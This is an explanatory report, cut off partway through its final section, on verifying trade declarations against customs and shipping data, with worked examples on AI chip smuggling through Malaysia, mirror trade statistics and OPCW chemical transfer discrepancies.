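# Checking State Declarations Against Trade, Customs and Shipping Data with AI

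## What states declare and what trade records show

A declaration here means a statement by a state or company of what it produced, traded or holds. Trade-data verification checks declarations against the records that trade creates, such as customs entries, cargo documents, vessel tracks and company accounts. Customs services make these checks to find unpaid duty, sanctions agencies to find evasion, and some treaty bodies to test what their members report. Statistical software now does much of the sorting, because no agency has the staff to read millions of entries.

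AI chips, the processors that train and run large AI models, have recently become worth checking too. The United States restricts their export, but smugglers still ship them abroad. Avellar and Grunewald argue in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) that tools built to enforce those restrictions could later help monitor international agreements on AI.

No treaty yet requires a state to declare how many AI chips it has, but Malaysia is preparing a fairly similar rule for data centers. According to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026), the trade minister wants a law that makes data centers report their electricity consumption and how many graphics processing units (GPUs, the most common kind of AI chip) they import. The count would cover only GPUs under US export controls, and the number imported can differ a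 good deal from the number in the data center.

### One shipment and its records

Suppose a manufacturer in Taiwan sells 100 AI servers to a company that runs a data center in Malaysia, and sends them by air. According to Tom's Hardware, a typical AI server holds eight chips at around $50,000 each, so the shipment contains 800 chips worth about $40 million. It leaves the following records.

| Record | Who writes it | Who can see it, and how soon | What it omits |
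|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial invoice | The seller | The buyer, the freight forwarder, banks and both customs services, around the time of shipment | Any later resale; who will use the servers |
| Export declaration | The seller or its customs broker | Taiwan's customs service, before departure; the public gets monthly totals by product and country some weeks later | What happens after arrival; in the public totals, also company names and chip models |
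| Air waybill (the document that describes an air shipment and names its parties) | The airline or freight forwarder, from the seller's instructions | The parties to the shipment and customs, at departure | Usually serial numbers; sometimes the real buyer, since the waybill for a consolidated load may name only forwarders |
| Import entry | The buyer or its agent | Malaysia's customs service, around arrival; the public gets monthly totals some weeks later | Where the servers go once customs releases them |
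| Company filings | Seller and buyer, separately | Anyone, sometimes for a fee; a listed Taiwanese seller reports revenue monthly, while a private Malaysian buyer files accounts once a year, months after the year ends | Quantities, and usually the names of customers and suppliers |
| Warehouse log | Whoever receives the goods at the data center | The operator, at once; auditors and inspectors only if they have a right to ask | Anything the operator does not enter |

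The warehouse log is the most useful of these records for counting chips, because a good one lists serial numbers, but outsiders have the least access to it.

The table does not include a US export filing because servers that fly straight from Taiwan to Malaysia do not depart from the United States, so no one has to file one. When servers do leave the United States, the exporter must first enter the details in a government database, the Automated Export System. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, can read these filings, as can the Census Bureau and US customs, but Avellar and Grunewald note that the government does not publish them. For the route from Taiwan to Malaysia, BIS has to rely on license applications, company reports and whatever the two governments choose to share.

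The records in the table also partly depend on one another. The broker copies the invoice into the export declaration, and the forwarder fills in the waybill from what the seller provides, so a false description at the start tends to reach every later document. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* describes a case that US prosecutors named Operation Gatekeeper, in which a smuggling network allegedly put fictitious branding on AI chips and classified them as "adapters" and "contactor controllers". The gross weight on a waybill is a partial exception, because airlines charge by weight and have a reason to check it.

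In *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, Harithas recommends digital waybills to counter forged paperwork. Avellar and Grunewald propose tracing a random sample of chips through every document from manufacturer to final facility, but they rate this check's effectiveness as low. They think that, on its own, it would work only against smugglers of low to moderate sophistication.

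### From designer to data center

Most AI chips pass through several companies before anyone uses them. Nvidia, the leading designer, owns no chip factory, so Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry, makes its chips. Other companies then build the chips into servers. The Taiwanese firms Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron assemble most AI servers, according to Tom's Hardware, and brands such as Dell, Super Micro and Lenovo sell servers under their own names.

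Some data centers buy directly from Nvidia or from a server builder. Others buy through distributors, and these purchases are harder to trace. Avellar and Grunewald count only a few major distributors, including TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics. These distributors mostly sell to resellers, which are small firms scattered across many countries, rather than to the final customer. If a Malaysian reseller sells the 100 servers to another Malaysian company, the sale creates an invoice and perhaps a delivery note, but no customs entry, because the servers don't cross a border.

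US law still covers that sale, because the controls apply to the chips wherever they are. They cover exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a country. Until November 2026, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), they required a license for advanced GPUs going to roughly 40 countries, and for companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another restricted country, wherever those companies operated. BIS had presumed denial of license applications for China, but in January 2026 it began to review applications for some earlier-generation chips case by case.

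According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 added Malaysia and several other countries to the list. The example shipment would therefore now need a license too, unless the recipient has a US parent. Transshipment, or sending goods to their destination through a third country, is often legal. The controls are meant to prevent diversion, which is moving goods to a user or country other than the one declared or authorized.

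### Why customs codes do not single out AI chips

The categories BIS uses for controlled chips do not match the categories customs services use. BIS identifies controlled chips by technical performance, under its own control numbers (3A090 for chips, 4A090 for computers that contain them). Customs services classify every traded product by HS code, its number in the Harmonized System.

An HS code narrows from left to right. Chapter 84 covers machinery, heading 8471 covers computers and their units, and 8471.50 covers processing units that do not come as part of a complete system. The first six digits are the same worldwide, and each country may add more. Economists at the US Federal Reserve, de Soyres, Haag and colleagues (2026), in *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*, identify three six-digit codes that carry most AI hardware:

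- 8471.50, processing units, such as Nvidia's DGX servers;
- 8471.80, other units of computers, such as the HGX baseboards that hold the chips inside a server;
- 8473.30, parts and accessories of computers, such as graphics cards.

All three also cover goods that have nothing to do with AI. In April 2026, U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The tariff classification of a data processing server from Poland* (2026) assigned the US code 8471.50.0150 to a Dell rack server that can hold six GPUs and whose uses include AI infrastructure. Eleven days later, the agency's *The tariff classification, country of origin, and eligibility* (2026) assigned the same code to five models of gaming PC. Both machines are processing units in a box, and the code does not depend on how fast they compute.

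Counting units instead of dollars does not help much, because one unit might be a gaming PC with one GPU or a server with eight. A rack with 72 might also count as one unit, depending on how the importer declares it.

Bare chips have a separate code, 8542.31, which the United States subdivides to list GPUs separately. But US imports under the GPU subdivision are far below what TSMC's production for Nvidia would imply. De Soyres and colleagues suggest that most GPUs cross the border already built into cards or servers, which customs classifies under other codes.

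To tax a few specific AI chips in January 2026, the US government had to add technical limits to the tariff codes. *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), a proclamation in the Federal Register, starts from the same three codes and adds limits on memory bandwidth and "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its score is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, which falls inside one of the two taxed bands (14,000 to 17,500). The newer B200 scores about 36,000, above both bands, so its importer uses the heading for goods outside the limits, which also covers gaming PCs. The added limits therefore identify only a narrow slice of AI hardware, and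 they exist only in the US tariff, so they don't help classify a shipment from Taiwan to Malaysia.

Waugh (2026), in *Trade in AI-Related Products*, used a large language model to decide which ten-digit US codes cover goods for AI infrastructure, and found that goods under those codes made up 23 percent of US imports in 2025. This method helps measure a boom, but it cannot distinguish a server from a gaming PC when both fall under the same code. An investigator needs the individual entry, with its description, price and weight, to do that.

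### Three kinds of comparison

The simplest check compares one declaration with another. An analyst can check Taiwan's recorded exports to Malaysia against Malaysia's recorded imports from Taiwan, or the quantity on a license application against the quantity on the waybill. This costs little, and the data for national totals are public. But two declarations may share a source. If the seller wrote "adapters" and the buyer's agent copied it, the papers will match even if the shipment contained something else.

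A declaration can also be checked against an observation made independently of the declaring party. An inspector might read serial numbers off the racks in the Malaysian data center and compare them with the numbers the company reported. This is stronger evidence, though people can stage what an inspector sees. In a 2026 indictment that Avellar and Grunewald describe, US prosecutors allege that men affiliated with Super Micro set out non-working replica servers with serial-number stickers to stand in for machines they had already shipped to China.

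The third comparison adds up flows over time to check whether they account for the stock the owner declares. If the Malaysian company started with nothing, imported 800 chips, sent 40 abroad for repair and scrapped 10, it should have 750. If it declares 700, the other 50 are unexplained. Such a gap can appear even if no single document is false, and this comparison can reveal chips gradually going missing that shipment-by-shipment checks would miss.

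It also needs current inventories, the data that governments are least likely to have. Avellar and Grunewald point out that BIS's license and export records show cumulative shipments, not what is on site today, and that its general recordkeeping rules do not require inventory logs. Companies with Data Center Validated End User status did have to keep such logs and report twice a year. The November 2026 rule abolished that status, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

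### Why a mismatch is only a question

Honest traders often produce mismatches. If the 100 servers leave Taiwan on December 30 and clear Malaysian customs on January 2, the two countries will record them in different years. The 50 missing chips might be in a second warehouse, or the company might have lawfully sold them to a neighbor.

Differences in classification alone can create a very large gap between two countries' trade records. In July 2025 the United States and Taiwan reported about $13 billion of trade with each other under the three AI-related codes combined. De Soyres and colleagues found that the United States put most of it under 8471.50, while Taiwan recorded more under the other codes. An analyst who compared only 8471.50 would have seen a discrepancy of billions of dollars that was not caused by smuggling. Adding the three codes together removes much of the problem but includes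 still more ordinary computers.

A mismatch between records should start an inquiry, such as asking for the invoice, calling the consignee or visiting the site. Trade data rarely contain the facts needed to tell whether there was a violation, such as what the license allowed and who ended up with the chips. Agreement between records is also limited evidence, because details from one false invoice easily spread to other records.

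### Anomaly detection, precision and recall

With millions of entries, officials need a way to choose which ones to question. Anomaly detection means finding records that differ from the pattern of the rest. A program may learn from past cases of fraud or, if it has no known cases, look for unusual records.

Price per kilogram, for example, can reveal mislabeled goods. An eight-chip server weighs somewhat more than 100 kilograms and contains perhaps $400,000 of chips, or around $3,000 per kilogram. Servers declared as "adapters" at that price would stand out among real adapters. This test would fail if the exporter also understated the value. Many unusual shipments are also innocent, such as a new data center's first large order.

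Precision and recall measure how well such a system works. Precision is the share of flagged cases that prove to be real violations, and recall is the share of real violations that the system flags. Suppose 1,000 consignments of servers enter a country and smugglers later divert 10 of them. The system flags 40 consignments, including 8 of the diverted ones, so officials investigate 32 legitimate consignments and miss 2 diverted ones. The system's precision is 8 out of 40, or 20 percent, and its recall is 8 out of 10, or 80 percent.

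Precision also depends on how common the offense is. If smugglers diverted only 5 consignments, and the system caught 4 of them and raised the same 32 false alarms, recall would still be 80 percent but precision would drop to 4 out of 36, about 11 percent.

Recall is much harder to measure than precision. Inspectors can follow up all 40 flagged consignments and see how many were diverted. To learn how many they missed, they would have to follow up a random sample of the 960 that weren't flagged. Only two of those were diverted, so a small sample would probably include neither.

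## Comparing two countries' records of the same trade

A mirror comparison checks one country's recorded exports against its partner's recorded imports of the same goods. It produces two totals, not a list of consignments for officials to inspect, but the totals are public, and the United Nations collects them in a database called Comtrade. Economists have long used the method to look for customs fraud and, since 2022, for evasion of the sanctions on Russia. In September 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, applied it to servers going from Malaysia to China.

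### The formula and the innocent gaps

The usual measure is a difference of logarithms:

gap = ln(M) − ln(X)

The gap between the two records is ln(M/X), where M is the value of imports that the receiving country records and X is the value of exports that its partner records. If Taiwan records $100 million of server exports to Malaysia, and Malaysia records $105 million of server imports from Taiwan, the gap is ln(1.05), or about 0.05. The gap is zero when the records agree and negative when the receiving country records less than its partner. Recording twice as much as the partner and recording half as much give gaps of the same size (0.69 and −0.69). The formula does not work when one side records nothing, so researchers usually count those cases separately.

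Two honest customs services rarely report the same figure. The table lists the main reasons.

| Innocent cause | Effect on the gap | Usual correction |
|---|---|---|
| Exporters value goods as they leave (f.o.b., "free on board"), while importers add freight and insurance (c.i.f.) | Slightly positive | Deduct an estimate of freight, or look only at changes over time |
| Goods leave in December and clear customs in January | Either sign | Compare whole years, or several years together |
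| A trading hub counts goods that only pass through it as its own exports | Negative for the hub, if the importer credits the original producer | Separate the hub's re-exports from its own products |
| The importer names the country of origin, while the exporter names the next port | Positive for the country of origin | Use import data by country of shipment, or add the hub's trade to the exporter's |
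| The two customs services choose different HS codes | Opposite signs in neighboring codes | Add the related codes together |
| A statistics office hides a product line that would reveal one company's business | Either sign, sometimes very large | Drop the line, or compare a broader category |

Freight accounts for little of the difference between two countries' records of AI server trade. The World Bank's *Malaysia Trade* page shows that Malaysia follows the usual convention of valuing exports without freight and imports with it. Even air freight at $10 per kilogram would add only 0.3 percent to the value of a server worth around $3,000 per kilogram.

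Trade through hubs is harder to reconcile. Suppose a factory in Malaysia sells a server to a dealer in Hong Kong, who resells it to a buyer in Shanghai. Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong, but China, which classifies imports by where they were made, may record an import from Malaysia. Comparing Malaysia's records with China's then shows an import with no matching export, even though no one made a false declaration.

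Some corrections also remove information that an investigator needs. For example, dropping confidential lines may remove products that only one or two companies trade, which could easily include expensive AI servers.

### Missing imports in China

Economists mostly treated these gaps as measurement error until Fisman and Wei (2003), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, tested whether the gap was larger where cheating saved more money. They compared Hong Kong's reported exports to China in 1998 with China's reported imports from Hong Kong by six-digit HS code, and matched each product with the Chinese tax on it (tariff plus value-added tax). Their gap is exports minus imports, the reverse of the formula above, so a larger number means more missing imports.

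Hong Kong was a difficult place to try this because goods from elsewhere that passed through it on their way to China were worth more than five times as much as its own direct exports. China was supposed to record those goods as imports from their country of origin, so Fisman and Wei used only Hong Kong's direct exports. They also dropped products for which direct exports were under 1 percent of the total, which left 1,663 products.

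They found that each extra percentage point of tax was associated with a gap about 3 percent larger. If one product's tax were ten points higher than another's, its ratio of recorded exports to recorded imports would be about a third higher. Honest errors are unlikely to produce this pattern. Chinese customs sometimes mistook goods passing through Hong Kong for Hong Kong's own, but the tax was the same either way, so these mistakes should not be related to the tax rate.

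The data also suggest that importers cheated by declaring goods as similar products with lower taxes. Among products taxed at the same rate, the gap was larger when similar products were taxed less. In furniture, for example, the 1996 gap was 64 percent higher for the most heavily taxed kinds than for the least taxed kinds within the same four-digit headings. China made the rates uniform in 1997, and the difference shrank to about 3 percent. Once Fisman and Wei allowed for this relabeling of products, they found no sign that importers understated total quantities.

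Fisman and Wei later studied trading hubs with Moustakerski. Economists had attributed these hubs to cheaper transport and the skills of middlemen. *Outsourcing Tariff Evasion* proposed that some goods also pass through hubs because the indirect route makes tariffs easier to evade.

The size of a gap does not measure fraud. In the Hong Kong data, the average gap was negative, which taken literally would mean that importers declared more than they bought. Fisman and Wei attribute this to goods that China wrongly recorded as coming from Hong Kong. The tax rate also explained little of how the gap varied between individual products, and only about a quarter of the variation after products with the same rate were averaged together. The study is good evidence that taxes encourage evasion, but it would be a poor basis for accusing the importers of any one product.

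Other researchers have added up trade gaps across many countries and products and called the sum illicit money. The economist Volker Nitsch has criticized such totals because so much of any gap can have an innocent cause. Defenders reply that the method also misses a lot of fraud, since traders who write the same false figure on both declarations leave no gap. That is true, but the totals are still unreliable, because the overcount and the undercount are both of unknown size and may not cancel. Nitsch's criticism is much weaker against a study like Fisman and Wei's, which tests only whether the gap moves with the incentive to cheat and so doesn't depend on the true level of trade.

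### Exports to Russia's neighbors

Sanctions create a similar incentive, and a list of sanctioned products can take the place of the tax rate. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, European exports to Russia collapsed while exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic rose sharply. All three belong to a customs union with Russia, so goods can cross into Russia with few checks. *The Eurasian roundabout* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2023) found that the change was concentrated in sanctioned goods. According to the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development's summary of the paper, exports to Russia fell about 80 percent more steeply for sanctioned goods than for others, while exports of sanctioned goods to the three countries rose by an extra 30 percent.

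The three economists then looked for goods that never reached the neighbors. A truck from Germany to Kazakhstan can cross Russia on the way and unload there. Germany would record an export to Kazakhstan, but Kazakhstan would record no import. In *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (2024), they measured this discrepancy with the log ratio of imports to exports, as in the formula above.

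From 2017 to 2021 the gap for the three neighbors stayed close to zero. It dropped by more than 0.4 in 2022 and fell further in 2023, and over $2 billion of goods were missing in each of those two years. The change was much larger for some products than the average. Before 2022, Armenia and the Kyrgyz Republic recorded between 89 and 110 percent of the vehicle parts that the EU and Britain reported sending them under one product code. In 2022 they recorded 30 percent. For one category of engine parts, the figure fell from 95 to 17 percent in a year.

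Chupilkin and colleagues made most of the corrections through the design of their study. They used annual totals to reduce the effect of transit times, and left out Austria, France and Malta as exporters because their published data had large gaps. Importers' figures had always included freight and insurance, so these could not explain a sudden change. The economists then made three comparisons at once: before and after sanctions, the three neighbors against other importers, and sanctioned goods against the rest. A fault in Armenian statistics that affected all goods alike would cancel out. By this measure, the import-to-export ratio fell by around an extra 30 percent for sanctioned industrial goods, and by an extra 18 percent for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

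In the same test, no comparable gap opened for India, which trades heavily with Europe and Russia but shares no border with the customs union. After the EU restricted the transit of dual-use goods through Russia in February 2023, losses of those goods declined relative to losses of other goods, as one would expect if the missing goods had been staying in Russia.

Chupilkin and colleagues estimate that half or slightly more of the extra trade with the three neighbors was lost in transit, and that all of the extra trade made up for less than 10 percent of the fall in direct exports to Russia. China and Turkey supplied far more. The trade has continued, and IntelliNews' *New report documents how Central Asian states abet Russian sanctions busting* describes a report that found rising flows of some high-priority goods from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan to Russia in 2025.

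Six-digit codes also limited the Russian study. The researchers counted 2,182 codes as sanctioned, but the EU had banned only some of the goods under many of them, such as clothing above a certain price. The researchers could not tell from the trade totals whether a given shipment contained banned goods.

### China's server imports from Malaysia

China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page. Isabel Juniewicz of Epoch AI concluded that the trade data were "consistent with" smugglers having moved over $3 billion of chips through Malaysia to China.

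The difference is $3.2 billion, and the formula gives a gap of ln(3.8/0.6), or about 1.85. That is slightly further from zero than the gap for the engine parts that vanished on the way to Armenia and the Kyrgyz Republic (ln 0.17, or about −1.77). The signs are opposite because the missing engine parts were recorded leaving Europe but not arriving, while the unmatched servers were recorded arriving in China but not leaving Malaysia.

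Freight cannot explain this. Shipping and insurance would have to cost more than five times as much as the servers themselves.

Timing is nearly as weak an explanation. A flight from Malaysia to China takes hours, so delays would affect a two-year total only through shipments near its start and end. For timing to explain the gap, Malaysia would have had to send billions of dollars of servers in the last days of December 2023 that China counted in 2024. Servers that left at the end of 2025 and cleared customs in 2026 would have made the gap smaller.

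Trade through hubs is a more plausible explanation. If dealers in Singapore or Hong Kong bought servers from Malaysian factories and sold them to China, Malaysia would record the hub as the destination, while China might still record Malaysia as the origin. Malaysia does build servers. According to the market research firm TrendForce (2025), the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn began mass production of server racks in the state of Johor in 2023, and a new Super Micro plant there, with a capacity of up to 5,000 racks a month, began shipping at the end of 2024. An analyst could test this explanation by adding up Malaysia's server exports to Singapore and Hong Kong and checking how much those two sent on to China. If those shipments accounted for the missing $3.2 billion, they would explain the gap in the statistics, but the trade might still violate US controls, which apply even when a chip reaches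 China through Hong Kong.

The origin rule also complicates the smuggling explanation. A server built in Taiwan that only passed through Malaysia should appear in Chinese records as an import from Taiwan. So either much of the $3.8 billion came from Malaysian plants, or importers gave Malaysia as the origin of machines made elsewhere. Both are possible. Chinese customs recorded some goods under the wrong origin in the Hong Kong data, and a smuggler who has repacked a server in Kuala Lumpur may well have papers listing Malaysia as its origin.

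A large gap could also arise if the two countries classified the same goods under different HS codes, as the United States and Taiwan did. If Malaysia classified the goods as computer parts and China classified them as servers, Malaysia's recorded exports of parts to China would exceed China's recorded imports of parts from Malaysia by about as much as the gap in servers. Adding the server and parts codes together would then close the gap.

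That check would not catch a smuggler who chose a customs code far from the codes for computers. In October 2026 Malaysian customs seized 30 servers with advanced AI chips at Kuala Lumpur's airport. According to the Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026), someone had falsely declared them as electric components, for re-export to another Asian country that officials did not name. If Chinese importers correctly declared similar shipments as servers, that would produce the gap that Epoch found. Malaysia's records should then also show more component exports to China than China's records show as component imports. But Malaysia sells China so many chips and other components that a surplus of $3 billion over two years could be hard to see.

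The seized servers were also in the airport's free trade zone, where goods can change planes without entering the local market. Countries differ in how fully their statistics cover such goods. If Malaysia's figures left them out, part of the gap would come from how the countries count trade, and smugglers would have another reason to use the zone. Part of the gap could also arise if Malaysia withheld data on some server exports to keep a manufacturer's business confidential.

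Freight and timing don't explain the gap, but routing, classification and free zones could each explain part of it. Testing those three would require data on Malaysia's trade with the hubs and in neighboring product codes. Epoch's phrase "consistent with" seems about right. The finding supports smuggling more strongly than any single innocent cause, mainly because the gap is so large, but it rests on one product and one pair of countries. Fisman and Wei could separate cheating from noise because they had data on 1,663 products and dozens of tax rates, and this finding has no equivalent.

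Analysts could make some of the missing comparisons the way the earlier studies did. They could check whether the gap existed before October 2022, when the United States began to restrict AI chips. They could run the same test on laptops, which no one needs to smuggle, or on servers that China buys from a country with no known smuggling route. They could also check whether the gap jumped in 2025, when Malaysia first required exporters to have a permit. Freight or a long-standing difference in codes would not easily explain such a jump.

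Even if smuggling explains most of the $3.2 billion gap, the number of chips involved is uncertain. The 30 seized servers were worth about $12.2 million, or roughly $400,000 each. At that price, $3.2 billion would buy about 7,900 servers, or 63,000 chips at eight per server. The real number could be lower if some of the machines were ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China. It could also be higher, because chips that both sides mislabeled would not appear in either total. For comparison, Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling to China through 2025 is computing power equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

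Shipment records show much less than the national totals. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that C4ADS, an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found $13.4 million of Nvidia chips going to China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2022 and 2025. The gap in the national totals is more than 200 times as large. Both figures can be right because C4ADS (2026) counted only chips named in the documents, and so would miss a server declared as electric components. The mirror comparison can detect such cases as long as one country declares the goods truthfully.

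### Why the importer might be more honest than the exporter

The smuggling explanation requires that Chinese importers declared servers that Malaysian exporters hid. Exporters would have more reason to hide them, because US export controls put most of the legal risk on the exporter. Suppliers may also add their own conditions. The Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte says it signs agreements that bar buyers from reselling to restricted destinations, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). A buyer who broke such an agreement and declared the export honestly would leave evidence of the breach in a government database.

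Malaysian law is less clear. The Associated Press reports that in 2025 Malaysia began to require permits for the export, transit and transshipment of high-performance AI chips of US origin. But more than a year later, The Rakyat Post wrote that the government admitted it had no specific law to stop physical re-exports of chips. The customs service has seized servers for lack of a permit, so the rule has some force. Even before the permit rule, exporters had to worry about US law and their suppliers.

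A US ban on a sale does not by itself make the import illegal in China. China officially discourages purchases of American AI chips, but Tom's Hardware cites multiple reports that Chinese authorities often ignore grey-market imports. False papers, however, could get the buyer into trouble with Chinese customs over tax. Customs services generally watch imports more closely than exports because they collect tax on imports. China charges no tariff on servers, so relabeling them wouldn't save the buyer any tariff, and a business with proper documents can normally reclaim the value-added tax. A clean import record also helps a buyer who wants to resell the servers or borrow against them.

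Chinese import declarations may not stay honest. If the US government starts to use Chinese import data against smugglers, their customers can ask for the servers to be declared as components on arrival too, and both countries' records will then contain the same false description. China could also stop publishing the figures. Some Chinese import records already look unreliable. Tom's Hardware reports that several high-value shipments into Hong Kong in the C4ADS data had suspiciously round values and no weight, freight or insurance figures.

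At least one server is confirmed to have taken this route. According to The Rakyat Post, Gigabyte used serial numbers to trace a rack with 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips, found in a Shanghai data center, to a Malaysian customer that had received it in late 2025. The rack had left Taiwan legally. This case doesn't show how much of the $3.2 billion followed the same route.

### A sudden surge in one country's exports

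An analyst with only one country's records can still look for a sudden increase. In March 2025 Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia, 366 percent more than a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. The March 2024 figure must therefore have been around $400 million.

TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) reported even larger figures, with $6.45 billion of GPU imports in the first four months of 2025 against $4.88 billion in all of 2024. Those figures came from Taiwanese government data through a post on X, and they are probably less precise than they appear. Tom's Hardware notes that Taiwan's public trade statistics show only the four-digit heading for computers, which covers everything from cheap laptops to AI servers. TrendForce also gives $2.4 billion for the March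 exports of computer systems, about half a billion more than Tom's Hardware does, although both cite the same Taiwanese trade agency.

The increase was real, but Malaysia had good reasons to buy servers. TrendForce lists Alibaba Cloud's third data center there, which opened in July 2025, and three Microsoft data centers, part of a $2.2 billion investment. Microsoft alone could not have caused the surge, since its whole investment, which also had to pay for buildings, was smaller than the reported GPU imports for April. Several such projects together might have caused it. The server plants in Johor also need Taiwanese components and ship finished racks to other countries. Some companies may have ordered early because they expected new US tariffs.

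Every country that builds data centers will produce a surge of this kind, so treating one as suspicious sets a low threshold and would probably raise many false alarms. It would help a little to compare Malaysia's import growth with growth in the Federal Reserve's (2026) monthly series of world imports of AI-related goods. But a country that was just becoming a data center hub would see its imports grow faster than the world's even if every chip stayed there.

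Following the servers after they arrive is more useful. The White House's *The Great Transshipment Scam* (2026), on Chinese goods that avoid US tariffs, distinguishes places that assemble and test products from places that mainly store, relabel and re-invoice them. Malaysia has both kinds of business. If its factories used the Taiwanese imports, its recorded exports of finished servers to the United States and elsewhere should have risen some months later. If its data centers installed them, their power use should have risen. If neither increase occurred and China's recorded imports from Malaysia rose, diversion would become the most likely explanation.

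Events in November 2026 may allow a cleaner test. The Rakyat Post reported that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to pause AI server shipments to Malaysia and three neighboring countries after the United States tightened its licensing rules for Southeast Asia. The pause does not cover ordinary servers. If China's recorded server imports from Malaysia fall sharply in the following months while Malaysia's other computer exports hold steady, AI servers were probably a large part of the $3.8 billion. Dealers could delay the fall by selling stock already in Malaysian warehouses.

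## How treaty bodies match importers' and exporters' declarations

Two treaty organizations can ask states about the trade they declare, whereas economists who find a gap in public trade statistics usually have nobody to ask. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) receives yearly declarations of trade in listed chemicals from both the exporting and the importing state, and writes to both when their figures differ. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) receives reports of nuclear equipment exports and can ask the importing state to confirm them. Although states make these declarations to be checked, the two states' figures don't match for most of the larger chemical transfers.

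### The OPCW's matching rule

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons but allows trade in chemicals with peaceful uses. It sorts the chemicals of concern into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents such as sarin, which have almost no peaceful uses. Industry buys most of the chemicals in the other two schedules, in modest amounts for Schedule 2 and in bulk for Schedule 3. Triethanolamine, a Schedule 3 chemical, is used in cosmetics but can also be used to make a mustard agent.

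Companies that trade in Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals report to a national authority, which adds up the year's imports and exports by chemical and partner country. According to UK government guidance, the British authority must send its totals to the OPCW by the end of March. In its report on 2024, the OPCW (2025) counted 102 states that declared the previous year's activities, 76 of them on time.

The OPCW's staff then compare the two totals for each chemical and pair of countries. They record a "transfer discrepancy" when

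|X − M| > T

where X is the weight that the exporting state declared, M is the weight that the importing state declared, and T is a threshold for that kind of chemical. If one state declared nothing, its figure is in effect zero. The thresholds are the same ones that determine whether a state has to declare its trade in the chemical at all.

| Group | Example | Threshold (per year) |
|---|---|---|
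| Schedule 2A, starred | BZ, a drug that causes delirium | 1 kg |
| Schedule 2A, others | Amiton, a nerve agent first sold as a pesticide | 100 kg |
| Schedule 2B | Thiodiglycol, an ink solvent that can make mustard gas | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 3 | Triethanolamine | 30 tonnes |

In a worked example from the OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022), State A declares that it exported 55 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical to State B, which declares an import of 20 tonnes. The difference is 35 tonnes, so the OPCW writes to both states. State A rechecks its records and finds that 20 of the 55 tonnes were a different Schedule 3 chemical. It corrects its entry to 35 tonnes, which reduces the difference to 15 tonnes, and the OPCW no longer counts it as a discrepancy.

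Nobody has explained those last 15 tonnes. The tolerance is small compared with the 569,311 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals that states traded in 2023, but a state could omit almost 30 tonnes of each chemical from its declared trade with each partner every year without receiving a letter. If both states omit a transfer, X and M are both zero and there is no discrepancy to detect, however large the shipment was.

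### Seven in ten do not match

The declarations for 2023 listed 1,613 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals between treaty members. Each was presumably a year's trade in one chemical between two countries, since states declare only yearly totals. Of the transfers, 807 were above the threshold, and 567 of those, or 70 percent, showed discrepancies. The discrepancies involved 89 states.

The discrepancy rate has hardly changed in years. The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) reports 581 discrepancies among 817 transfers for 2019, or 71 percent. The OPCW has since issued its guidance and a standard reply form. In November 2024, officials from 128 states met in The Hague and discussed how to resolve discrepancies, among other topics (OPCW, 2025). Such efforts may help states explain discrepancies but have not yet prevented them.

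A discrepancy is therefore very weak evidence of cheating. Suppose a state deliberately concealed one transfer in every hundred, and each concealment produced a discrepancy. With 70 percent of all transfers showing discrepancies, a transfer with a discrepancy would have only a 1.4 percent chance (1 ÷ 70) of being concealed.

Schedule 1 chemicals have a much better record. States declared 29 transfers for 2023, and in 28 cases both the sender and the receiver had notified the OPCW and declared the transfer. The treaty requires both governments to give notice before each Schedule 1 transfer, so their officials are describing the same known shipment. For the other schedules, each government adds up its own companies' reports months after the trade. Advance notice is probably not the only reason, because 29 transfers of extremely dangerous chemicals get more care than hundreds of bulk shipments.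 But the contrast suggests that a chip declaration would be easier to check if both governments reported individual shipments in advance.

### How honest declarations come to differ

The OPCW describes drafting errors as "one of the most frequent causes" of discrepancies. Most mismatches are probably clerical, since 89 states produce them at a steady rate, but nobody has published a count. Some officials declare liters as kilograms or kilograms as tonnes. Others misread the comma in figures such as "1,500 tonnes", which means fifteen hundred tonnes in some countries and one and a half in others.

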